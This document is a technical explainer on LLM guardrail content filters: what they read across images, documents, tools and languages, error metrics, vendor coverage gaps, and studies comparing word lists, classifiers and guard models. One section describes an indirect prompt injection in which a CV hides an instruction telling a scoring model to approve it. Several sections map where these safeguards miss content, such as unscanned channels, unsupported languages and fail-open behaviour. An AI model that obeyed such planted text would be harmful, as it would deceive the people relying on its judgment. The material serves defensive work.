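# Detecting sensitive requests across languages and input channels in LLM guardrails

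## What a content filter reads and how it decides

Companies that build a chatbot or an assistant on a large language model usually surround the model with software, called a guardrail, that inspects inputs and outputs and can block them. The part of the guardrail that judges content is the content filter. Its main job is to catch sensitive requests, meaning requests that the deployer's policy requires the system to refuse, restrict or handle with care. Policies vary widely. A bank may bar investment advice, while a general assistant refuses help with weapons and treats questions about suicide with care. One advantage of a guardrail is that an operator can update it without retraining the model, as *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) points out.

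Depending on the product, the model processes photographs, PDFs, search results and text in dozens of languages, as well as typed English. A filter built for typed English may receive only part of that input, or receive all of it but interpret it poorly.

### The path of one request

Suppose someone using a health-information assistant photographs the Tagalog label on a bottle of tablets and types "How many of these can I take at once?" The operator's policy is to treat questions about overdoses with care. The typed words could just as well be about cough sweets, since whatever makes the request sensitive is on the label.

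The application first assembles a prompt, which is everything the model will process for this turn. The prompt contains the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation, the typed question and the photograph. It often also contains passages the application has fetched from a document store, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a typical sequence from there for Amazon's model-hosting service. The guardrail checks the input against all of its policies in parallel. If the input triggers any policy, the service sends the user a prepared message and discards the model's run. Otherwise, the model writes an answer, and the guardrail checks that too before returning it unchanged, masking sensitive details in it, or replacing it with prepared text. In the tablet example, the components receive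 the following.

| Component | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Input filter | The typed question; the photograph, earlier turns and retrieved passages only if the application passes them on |
| Model | The whole prompt |
| Answer filter | The draft answer; in some systems also the conversation that led to it |
| User | The answer, an altered answer or a prepared message |

The model receives the whole prompt, but the filter receives only what the application passes to it, sometimes by design. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains how a developer can put tags around the user's question so that the guardrail skips everything else. This can make sense because the developer wrote the system prompt, the search results may come from a trusted source, earlier turns may already have passed a check, and shorter text is quicker and cheaper to evaluate. But such a query-only filter,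 which reads only the user's typed message, would miss a sensitive question inside a pasted report unless the developer tagged the report too.

A filter can check more points when an assistant uses tools. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers four: the user's input, the assistant's call to a tool, the content the tool returns, and the final output. A developer who sets controls only for input and output leaves the tool traffic unscanned. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five stages, including separate ones for retrieved documents and conversation flow, and describes input and output checks as the most common.

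### Four kinds of layer

An input filter judges the request before the model answers it. It can be a word list, which flags text containing listed terms; a trained classifier; or a guard model, which is a language model trained to judge whether a request or an answer breaks a safety policy. An input filter stops a bad request early, but it can't use the model's answer to decide.

The model's own refusals come from its training and apply to every request by default. The model's provider sets them, so an operator needs further training to add a restriction of its own, as Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Security Modules*.

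An answer filter checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. Some answer filters receive only the answer. An exchange classifier evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adopted this design at Anthropic because some answers look harmless when read without the question.

Internal-state monitoring uses the numbers that the model computes while it produces each piece of text. The usual tool is an activation probe, a small classifier that weighs those numbers and turns them into a score. It doesn't need a second model to reread the conversation. But Zhang and colleagues stress that a probe can only detect behaviour that the model represents internally, whereas an outside guard has its own knowledge.

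How the layers divide the work depends on the order in which they act. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) ran 970 test prompts through a pipeline in which Jev guarded Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Jev is a model that returns a probability for whatever judgment a developer specifies, here whether a text is harmful. Of the prompts, 720 were labeled harmful and 250 were harmless questions chosen because they sound dangerous. The pipeline blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and let those below 0.3 straight through. For prompts in between, Jev also checked Qwen's answer.

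The input filter stopped 662 prompts, and the model refused 15 of the rest. Jev reviewed 79 answers and blocked 13 of them. 280 answers reached the user, 40 of them to prompts labelled harmful. The model refused so few prompts because the input filter had already stopped most of those it would have refused. Without the input filter, the same model refused 196.

Six of the answer filter's 13 blocks were for harmless prompts. The filter received only the answer, without the question, which can help or hurt. "What is suicide?" scored 0.59 as a prompt, so a simple input check with a threshold of 0.5 would have blocked it, but the answer scored 0.03 and was correctly let through. A harmless question about choking an opponent in judo scored high at both stages and stayed blocked. All of these prompts were typed English text, so the counts don't show how many photographs or Tagalog prompts each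 layer would block.

### Reading, understanding and acting

A claim that a filter "supports" images or Hindi can mean that the content reaches the filter, that the filter classifies it well, or that something useful happens afterwards.

Whether content reaches the filter depends on how the system routes its inputs, which documentation and a few test files can usually establish. Unlike a query-only filter, the safety checks described in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A user of those models can therefore trigger a block with content they never typed.

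It is harder to establish whether a content filter understands what it reads, and giving it more text can make its verdicts less accurate. In one study, five guard models each judged 6,795 harmful queries twice, once alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. Adding the passages flipped the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, so that a harmful query passed as safe. Verdicts on answers flipped in 8.4% of cases. Neither letting the models reason longer nor telling them about the added context helped much. Given this set-up, a simple precaution is to judge the query both alone and in context, and to act if either check flags it. This would keep misses at or below the query-alone level but cause more false alarms.

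A filter can also misjudge a text it receives in full because of the language the text is in. English, Spanish and Mandarin are high-resource languages, meaning developers have huge amounts of text in them for training models. Low-resource languages have little such text, even if they have many speakers. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers, but most research still treats it as low-resource. A model or filter generally learns less about a language when it is trained on less text in that language, but how much less has to be measured.

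Romanised text and code-switching, both common in everyday writing, make filtering harder. Romanised text is text in Latin letters from a language that normally uses another script, as when people type Hindi on an English keyboard. Its spelling varies, so the Hindi word for "no" appears as *nahi*, *nahin* and *nai*. Code-switching means mixing two or more languages in one message. "Kal meeting hai, please report bhej dena" (there's a meeting tomorrow, please send the report) is an ordinary message that does both. A filter that first detects the language and then picks a matching classifier has no clearly right classifier to pick for it. A list of exact terms, which the word filter in AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* uses, misses any spelling that nobody has added. A trained classifier can learn the variants if its training data contained them.

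The operator decides what happens after a verdict. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes one mode that only logs violations and another that also blocks them, and recommends starting with logging only to see how often the filter would flag something. Anthropic's Fable models hand many flagged requests to a less capable model, block some outright, and pause the conversation if the user has turned model switching off. In a cascade, a lightweight check screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more computationally intensive one. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade and note that its main advantage is that the first stage can tolerate many more false alarms, because a flag there leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

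According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter in its Azure OpenAI service is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and the response includes an error entry showing that filtering wasn't completed. An application can check for this entry and hold the answer back. If it doesn't check, it will deliver unfiltered text without anyone noticing.

### Counting the errors

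A filter can let a harmful request through or flag a harmless one. The invented counts below are for 1,000 requests.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that the filter lets through, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%.

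Most filters produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which the filter acts. With 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests, lowering the threshold might catch 90 harmful requests instead of 80 but flag 180 harmless ones instead of 45. The miss rate would fall from 20% to 10%, and the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 20%. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found the same trade-off when they used Jev as a plain input filter with a threshold of 0.5. Answers to harmful-labelled prompts fell from 527 of 720 to 17, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3 of 250 to 27.

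F1 summarizes the table in one number, which is 1 for a perfect filter. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 125) and recall (the share of harmful cases caught, here 80 of 100). It equals twice the correct flags divided by the sum of twice the correct flags, the false alarms and the misses, which here is 160 / (160 + 45 + 20), or 0.71.

F1 depends on how common harmful requests are in the test, which matters when comparing published results. If the same filter receives 10,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, the miss rate and false-alarm rate stay at 20% and 5%, but there are 495 false alarms and F1 drops to 0.24. The share of harmful requests in real traffic is probably closer to this than to a benchmark's. The best threshold also depends on which F1 is used. For Jev, the F1 for detecting harmful prompts peaked at a threshold of 0.60, while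 the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts, computed on the outcome of the whole pipeline, peaked at 0.74.

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a filter scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. It needs no threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, suppose two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.7, and three harmless ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

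Now suppose the same filter gives every text exactly half that score when the text is in another language. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but with the threshold at 0.5, the filter now misses both harmful texts it caught in English. A good AUC in a new language therefore means that a usable threshold may exist there, though it may not be the English one.

Averages can hide this completely. The 20 misses in the table could be 4 out of 80 harmful requests in English and 16 out of 20 in Bengali, which are miss rates of 5% and 80%. Separate counts for each language would show the difference.

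All of these measures also depend on someone first deciding what counts as harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including a margin of very probably harmless ones. The company later rewrote the rules for what to block and retrained the classifier on them. In its tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model then fell by about 85%.

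### Sensitive requests and planted instructions

A document can also carry an indirect prompt injection, in which a third party with no access to the system writes something that the model treats as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV for the model to approve it.

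A filter for sensitive requests has to recognise what a user is asking for, in whatever form it arrives, such as a photo of a tablet label, and compare that with a policy. A filter for injection has to recognise text that tries to give the model orders from a place where only information belongs, such as the hidden line in a CV that the recruiter never wanted obeyed. The CV line contains no forbidden subject for a harm classifier to flag, and a plain question about overdoses contains no injected orders for an injection detector to flag. Microsoft accordingly lists "indirect attacks" separately from both its harm categories and "user prompt attacks", in which the user tries to talk the model out of its own rules. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *prompt injection* more broadly, as covering any untrusted input that exploits being joined to a more trusted party's prompt,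 whoever wrote it.

Prompt injection and sensitive requests also need different remedies. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent injection, because language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. He advises developers to limit what the system can do while it processes untrusted text. Removing the model's tools does little to make a sensitive request safer, because the harm is usually in the answer itself.

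## Listing the input channels and checking what the filter covers

Before choosing or judging a filter, an operator needs a list of every route content can take to the model. For each route, the list should record whether a filter reads the content, in which languages, and what happens to content the filter can't read. The table below is a first attempt at this list, with invented entries, for the health-information assistant that received the photographed tablet label.

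| Input channel | Does a filter read it? | Languages tested | If the filter can't read it | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed message | Yes | English, Spanish | Passes | Test Tagalog |
| Earlier turns | No, the application submits only the newest message | None | Passes | Add a check that reads the conversation |
| Photograph | No, image filtering is off | None | Passes | Turn it on and test it with labels |
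| Uploaded document | Text yes, pictures inside it unknown | English | Passes | Upload a test file containing a picture |
| Voice message | Only the transcript | English | User sees a request to type instead | Test Spanish and Tagalog speech |
| Retrieved passages | No | None | Passes | Submit them to the filter |
| Tool results, such as web pages | No | None | Passes | Add a check after each tool call |
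| Stored memory | Unknown | None | Unknown | Find where the application inserts it |

Each row also needs a date and some evidence, such as a setting or the result of a test upload. The easiest way to find missing rows is to log a few complete prompts as the model receives them and trace where each part came from.

Agents, meaning assistants that act by calling tools, need a longer list. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight points at which software can check an agent: start-up, user input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, final output and shutdown. The check before a model call is especially useful because it inspects everything about to go to the model. It can catch content from an unlisted channel, provided the filter can read that kind of content.

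### Which languages the vendors have tested

AWS warns in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that its guardrails are "ineffective with languages that aren't supported". The supported languages depend on the filter and its tier, which is either Classic (the older version) or Standard (the newer one). Microsoft and Google Cloud publish shorter lists. Google's list is for Model Armor, its service for screening prompts and answers, and appears in the June 2025 entry of the *Model Armor release notes*.

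| Filter | Languages the vendor lists |
|---|---|
| Amazon content filters, Standard tier | More than 80 languages and script variants, 17 of them tuned as well as tested |
| Amazon content filters, Classic tier | English, French, Spanish |
| Amazon word filters | English, French, Spanish |
| Microsoft filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Chinese |
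| Microsoft custom categories | English |
| Google harm and injection filters | English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, German, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese, Korean |

AWS labels a language "optimized and supported" if it tuned and tested the underlying models for that language, and "supported" if it only tested them. Hindi has the first label, while Bengali, Tagalog, Javanese and Swahili have the second. None of these lists includes miss rates, so an operator can't tell from the AWS list how well the filter did on Tagalog in testing.

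Microsoft advertises support for more than 100 languages in its catalogue entry for the same service, *Azure AI Content Safety*. The eight on the list are those Microsoft says it specifically trained and tested on, and it adds that quality may vary in others. The inventory should therefore count only those eight as tested until the operator has tested others.

Coverage can also differ between two filters in the same guardrail. AWS lists Amharic, Hausa, Zulu and romanised Hindi for its denied topics, which an operator describes in ordinary words, but not for its content filters. An operator with many users who write romanised Hindi could therefore describe the most important sensitive requests as denied topics and test those. The Standard tier allows 1,000 characters for each description and the Classic tier allows 200, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. Standard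 also requires turning on cross-region inference, which lets Amazon process requests in other regions, so an operator with rules about where its data may go should check those first.

Model Armor has a multi-language setting that the developer must turn on. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* explains that if the developer also declares a language, the service evaluates the text in that language without trying to detect it. If an application with English menus declares English for every message, Model Armor could evaluate a Tagalog question as English. It's safer to declare a language only when the message is certain to be in it. For languages that no filter lists as supported, the main options are translating the text before filtering it and using a guard model trained on more languages.

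### Images, documents and sound

Amazon's guardrails filter text by default, but the operator has to switch on image filtering. According to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, the image filter accepts only PNG and JPEG files, up to 4 MB each and 20 per request. If an image contains text, the filter evaluates only the first 100 words, which is enough for a tablet label but not for a photographed leaflet. The application can use OCR to extract the leaflet's full text and submit it to the text filter.

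The image filter's categories depend on the AWS region, the location of the data centres that run the service. In Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo, the filter covers hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct (which includes crime) and prompt attacks. In London, Mumbai and several other regions, where the feature is still a preview, it leaves out misconduct and prompt attacks. AWS's sample configuration applies the misconduct filter only to text, so a developer who copies it needs to add images to that line in regions that support it.

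None of the six categories covers self-harm or medicines, so the filter could read the Tagalog label perfectly and still not flag it. The operator would have to write its rule about overdoses as a denied topic and apply it to the text extracted from the label. Microsoft's default filters for models that accept images do cover self-harm, at medium severity and above.

Google Cloud screens PDFs, plain text, CSV files and the main Word, PowerPoint and Excel formats, as well as JPEG, PNG and BMP images of up to 4 MB. Image screening, which Google introduced as a preview in June 2026, works only in its US and EU multi-regions. Each image request can contain only one image and no text, so for the tablet question, the filter never checks the typed words and the label together. Submitting the question and the extracted label text as one piece of text would fix this.

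Conversations pose a similar problem because Model Armor evaluates each message independently, and Google advises developers to submit only the user's newest message, without the history or the system prompt. If the user follows up with "And for a child?", the filter lacks the context to interpret the question. To have such follow-ups judged correctly, an operator needs another check that covers the conversation, such as an exchange classifier.

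Size limits matter most for documents. In September 2025, Google introduced a 4 MB limit on files and text in Model Armor, which skips anything larger. In August 2026, it raised the limit for Model Armor's harm and injection filters to 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters. An application can split a longer document into overlapping parts and submit each one, so that a sentence on a boundary appears whole in at least one part.

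Model Armor doesn't support audio or video. Microsoft applies default filters to its audio models but excludes Whisper, which turns speech into text. Applications usually handle speech by submitting the transcript to a text filter. If the application passes a Whisper transcript to a chat model that has the default filters, those filters check it as part of the prompt. A transcript that goes straight to a screen or a database needs a separate check. For video, an application has to submit still frames as well as the transcript.

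### How one product's coverage changes

A company's filter may support images without screening the ones its users send. Model Armor screens text, documents and images when an application calls it directly. Google Cloud lists six ready-made integrations with its other services, and five of them screen only text. The exception is Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant. There, the filter covers Google's own agents and those that employees build in the app, but not an organisation's custom agents, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*. Developers of custom agents can call Model Armor directly.

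Model Armor's integration with Google's Agent Platform, through which developers call Gemini models, covers only text in non-streaming calls, where the model returns its whole answer at once. If a developer switches to streaming so that users see the answer appear word by word, the integration no longer applies, and the application has to use Model Armor's own streaming interface. Turning the integration on from the command line starts it in log-only mode, so the operator has to switch it to blocking.

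Tool traffic needs its own checks. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* proposes three checkpoints: before content reaches the model, before each tool call, and after each tool returns. Its sample code reads text but not images, checks only the newest user message at the first checkpoint, and skips tool parameters nested inside lists or other structures, so developers who adopt it should fill these gaps. Since June 2026, operators using AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, have also been able to apply guardrails at a gateway outside the agent's code (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). These guardrails cover calls to tools, models and other agents that go through the gateway.

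Microsoft's checks on tool calls and tool results are in preview and work only for agents built in its Foundry Agent Service. A guardrail assigned to such an agent completely replaces the guardrail on the underlying model. If the model has a strict violence filter and the agent's guardrail has a lax one, the agent runs with the lax filter. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a similar rule. If a request names a Model Armor template (a saved set of filters and thresholds), the template overrides the project-wide settings and the platform ignores its own safety filters. Adding a guardrail can therefore remove existing protection. The inventory should record the settings that actually apply to a request, and a test through the finished application is the best way to confirm them.

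### Keeping the entries current

A vendor's documentation pages sometimes contradict each other. According to Google's overview of Model Armor, the filter doesn't screen images inside files, and Google's list of integrations repeats this for Gemini Enterprise. But the page on the Gemini Enterprise integration includes images inside uploaded documents in what is screened. AWS's general description of guardrails excludes image-generation models, but its page on image filtering gives code for using guardrails with them. In both cases, some of the documentation is probably out of date. An operator can check in a few minutes whether Google's filter screens images inside files by uploading a document that contains a picture the filter blocks when it is sent on its own.

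Coverage can also change without the operator doing anything. AWS automatically updates the models behind its guardrails and recommends continued testing. In September 2026, Google moved templates that follow its "Stable" label to a new filter version in most regions. In early September, a template in Melbourne or Seoul that kept all processing in the region could run only Google's filter for personal and confidential data. Google added the harm and injection filters in Melbourne on September 24. An operator in Seoul that needs those filters can allow processing elsewhere, if the law and its contracts permit, or run a separate filter locally.

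The inventory should record the tier, region, integration and filter version next to each date. Running the same small set of test files on a schedule and after each announced update will catch many changes that nobody announced clearly.

### Blocking or passing what the filter couldn't read

Some content will still reach the application unscanned because the file is too large, the format is wrong or the filter is down. The application can block this content (failing closed) or let it through (failing open). Google's Agent Platform integration skips the check and continues with the request if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error. Gemini Enterprise lets the administrator choose what happens in that case, and by default it blocks all requests, including legitimate ones, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*. An operator who wants the Agent Platform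 to fail closed can call Model Armor directly and hold each request until a verdict arrives.

The application must be able to distinguish content that was scanned and found clean from content that wasn't scanned. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* describes one field for whether any filter found a match and another for whether all, some or none of the filters ran. An application that reads only the first field could treat a failed scan as a clean one, so applications should pass content only when there is no match and every filter ran. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* describes a reply that includes counts of the characters and images the guardrail covered, alongside the totals in the request. If the request contains three images and the guardrail covered two, the application should hold the request. Neither check can reveal a file that the application never submitted, and Amazon's counts don't show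 whether the filter understood the language.

The harm from failing open or failing closed depends on how long the gap in coverage lasts. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 1% are harmful. A 15-minute filter outage affects about 104 requests. Failing open would let roughly one harmful request reach the model unscreened, while failing closed would turn away about 103 harmless ones, whose senders could try again shortly. Now suppose 500 requests a day arrive in a language the filter doesn't support. Failing open would let through about five harmful requests every day, and perhaps more once people learn of the gap. Failing closed would refuse about 495 harmless requests every day, all from speakers of the same language.

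Failing closed is reasonable during a short outage if a single harmful answer could do serious damage, and an automatic retry will often spare the user any delay. A low-risk application could fail open if it still checks the answers. Both choices are poor for a lasting gap in coverage, so the operator should convert the content into something the filter can read. The application can resize an image, split a document, transcribe speech or translate a message, then scan the result. If conversion fails, it can ask the user to type the relevant part.

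If a user's photograph is too large, the message should explain that the assistant couldn't read the file, without suggesting that the user broke a rule. On a health assistant, the message should also include the number for emergency services or a poison centre, because the blocked question might be about tablets somebody has already swallowed.

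## Choosing between word lists, classifiers and guard models

A filter can check text with a word list, a trained classifier or a guard model. These methods make different mistakes, and the differences matter more when users write in several languages.

### How each detector reaches a verdict

A harmless prompt can contain a dangerous-looking word. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a computer process, which means stopping a frozen program.

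A word list with an entry for "kill" flags any message that contains the word, whether it is a question or a threat to kill somebody. If the message is in Spanish, an English list flags neither, because it has no entry for *matar* ("to kill"). The operator can add Spanish entries, but each form of the verb needs its own, and some will also be words in other languages. *Mata* means "kills" in Spanish and "eye" in Tagalog, so on a health assistant that entry would also flag Tagalog messages about a sore eye.

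A classifier learns from examples. Islam and Surdeanu built one in which a small language model, called an encoder, splits the prompt into words or pieces of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. The numbers also depend on the surrounding words, so "kill" gets different numbers next to "process" than next to "someone". The classifier takes a weighted average of these lists, and a final layer converts the average into a probability that the prompt is unsafe.

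OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier never receives the policy itself. It has to infer the rules from texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe, so its results depend heavily on which texts are used. Islam and Surdeanu trained the same classifier on three datasets and tested each version on *XSTest* (2023), which includes harmless prompts containing words like "kill". The version trained on AEGIS2.0 flagged 22% of the harmless prompts, the ToxicChat version 11.2% and the WildGuardMix version 1.6%. The ToxicChat version had about half the false alarms of the AEGIS2.0 version but a slightly lower F1, so it must have missed more of the harmful prompts.

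*XSTest* calls this kind of false alarm "lexical overfitting" and suggests training on contrasting examples, such as a question about killing a process next to one about killing a person. Islam and Surdeanu's classifier also highlights the words that led to each verdict. If a reviewer finds "kill" highlighted in a harmless question, the team knows what kind of example to add to the training data.

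A guard model is usually a larger language model that writes its verdict as text, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Most guard models learn a fixed set of categories in training. Others, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take the operator's written policy along with the message. gpt-oss-safeguard also writes out its reasoning before giving a conclusion. The policy could say that requests to hurt people are sensitive and that technical uses of "kill" are fine, and the operator could change it without retraining the model. An operator can also prompt a general-purpose model for a verdict without training it for the task, which *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists as zero-shot detection.

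### How much guard models depend on single words

A guard model can use the whole sentence, but it still relies on individual words. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) measured this for WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model, by running each test prompt twice, once normally and once with its words shuffled. Shuffling destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, so the second score shows roughly how much the words contribute by themselves. The researchers subtracted that contribution from the original score.

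When Tasawong and colleagues did this for words common in harmful training examples, average precision over six benchmarks rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%, so the miss rate more than doubled, from 6.4% to 13.7%. The same words had been causing both false alarms and correct detections. They conclude that the problem has to be fixed in training, with more varied examples and methods that reward attention to intent.

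*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found a related problem by showing guard models *XSTest* prompts, a tenth of each prompt at a time. The scores of models that output a verdict word often jumped towards "unsafe" as soon as a suspicious fragment appeared. The paper's model, LLaDA-Guard, instead compares how well the whole text fits safe and unsafe examples, and its scores changed more gradually.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared three guard models with a list of sexual terms on English web sentences. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.25 against the list, and MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard both scored about 0.50. These scores are weak evidence that the guard models match words, because a model that understood every sentence would also flag some sexual content.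 Two linguistics students would have kept 91.3% of the guard-flagged sentences in a sample of 500. A chatbot's false-alarm rate could be much lower, because the researchers deliberately filled the sample with cases on which the systems disagreed, and asked the students whether to remove a text from a collection.

In the study, Qwen3Guard agreed with MD-Judge at 0.60 but with Llama Guard at only 0.30, partly because their developers designed them for different policies. Among sentences that four older filters had all passed, more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups. Replacing one guard model with another therefore also changes the policy, so operators should compare the models' categories first.

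It should also test ordinary questions from the groups it serves. Among sentences that at least one older filter had flagged, Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of those mentioning transgender people and 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people. A health assistant with a similar bias could block routine questions from transgender patients.

### Five systems in eleven languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of all three kinds of detector. It uses two groups of cases that a detector can't separate by vocabulary, selected from public hate speech test suites whose cases native speakers had written or checked.

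The harmless group contained 882 to 973 cases per language that look like hate, such as a message that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The hateful group contained 138 to 145 statements per language without any slurs, swearing or explicit insults.

The word list was HurtLex, which extends an Italian source to more than fifty languages, largely by translation. The classifier was an open toxicity model trained on fourteen languages. The three guard models were PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters). The table gives each system's false-alarm rate followed by its miss rate, in percent, for four of the languages.

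| System | English | Spanish | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 / 60.7 | 36.5 / 62.9 | 4.3 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 / 42.1 | 55.7 / 29.3 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 57.7 / 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3 / 15.0 | 48.9 / 19.3 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 22.7 / 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2 / 8.6 | 30.5 / 9.3 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 19.9 / 77.1 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 / 0.7 | 63.5 / 4.3 | 69.0 / 15.9 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

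In English, the word list flagged more than half of the harmless cases and missed 60.7% of the hateful ones. In Arabic, it flagged only 4.3% of the harmless cases but missed every hateful one. In romanised Hindi, it flagged nothing, because its Hindi entries are all in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script. Comparing only false-alarm rates would therefore make the list seem to work best for Hindi speakers. The guard models also had their lowest false-alarm rates and highest miss rates in romanised Hindi.

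Across the eleven languages, the rank correlation between the word list's false alarm rate and its miss rate was -0.91, where -1 would mean that the order of the languages by false alarms was the exact reverse of their order by misses. The list, HurtLex, matches a lot of English text and very little Arabic text. The more it matches, the more harmless messages it flags and the fewer hateful ones it misses, so how well it covers a language largely determines which error speakers of that language get.

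A longer list doesn't solve this. Sabadin and colleagues had removed very common words, such as "people", from HurtLex. When they put those words back, the list missed fewer of the hateful English cases (45.7%, down from 60.7%) but wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones (70.2%, up from 52.7%). A new entry helps only if the word is more common in harmful messages than in harmless ones. Most of the hateful statements the list caught contained names of groups, such as "gay" or "black", and those words also caused false alarms.

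A word list would probably do better on real traffic, where most harmless messages don't resemble hate and many hateful ones contain slurs. But the trade-off would remain where harmless and harmful messages share vocabulary. For example, many ordinary questions to a health assistant use the same words as questions about overdoses.

The toxicity classifier's errors were also negatively correlated, at -0.73, but for a different reason. Its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it missed 54.3% of the hateful French statements and flagged 57.8% of the harmless Portuguese ones. Separate thresholds for each language would even out these rates, but they can't make the classifier better at distinguishing hateful statements from harmless ones.

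AUC measures that ability directly. The word list gives no scores, so its column shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed. In English, the list caught 39.3% of hateful cases and passed 47.3% of harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.43, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The first column of figures shows the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who labelled the same cases.

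| Language | Native speakers | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Toxicity classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
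| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The two larger guard models were clearly the best in nine languages, with an average AUC of 0.81 against 0.65 for the small one. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, all three guard models scored between 0.54 and 0.59, close to guessing, and the larger Qwen3Guard missed more hateful statements than the smaller one. The guard models' developers had covered both languages, and PolyGuard's training data included them, so a vendor's list of supported languages is a poor guide to results. In romanised Hindi, the simple toxicity classifier ranked the cases better than any guard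 model.

PolyGuard missed the fewest statements in every language except romanised Hindi, but it flagged 57% to 69% of the harmless cases. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for borderline content. When the researchers counted that label as a flag, the small Qwen3Guard model flagged 78% to 85% of harmless cases in ten of the languages, so stricter settings aren't much use on this test.

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were guard models in French, where the native speakers themselves had labelled 55% of the harmless cases hateful, so the French cases were probably just contentious. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch, where the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

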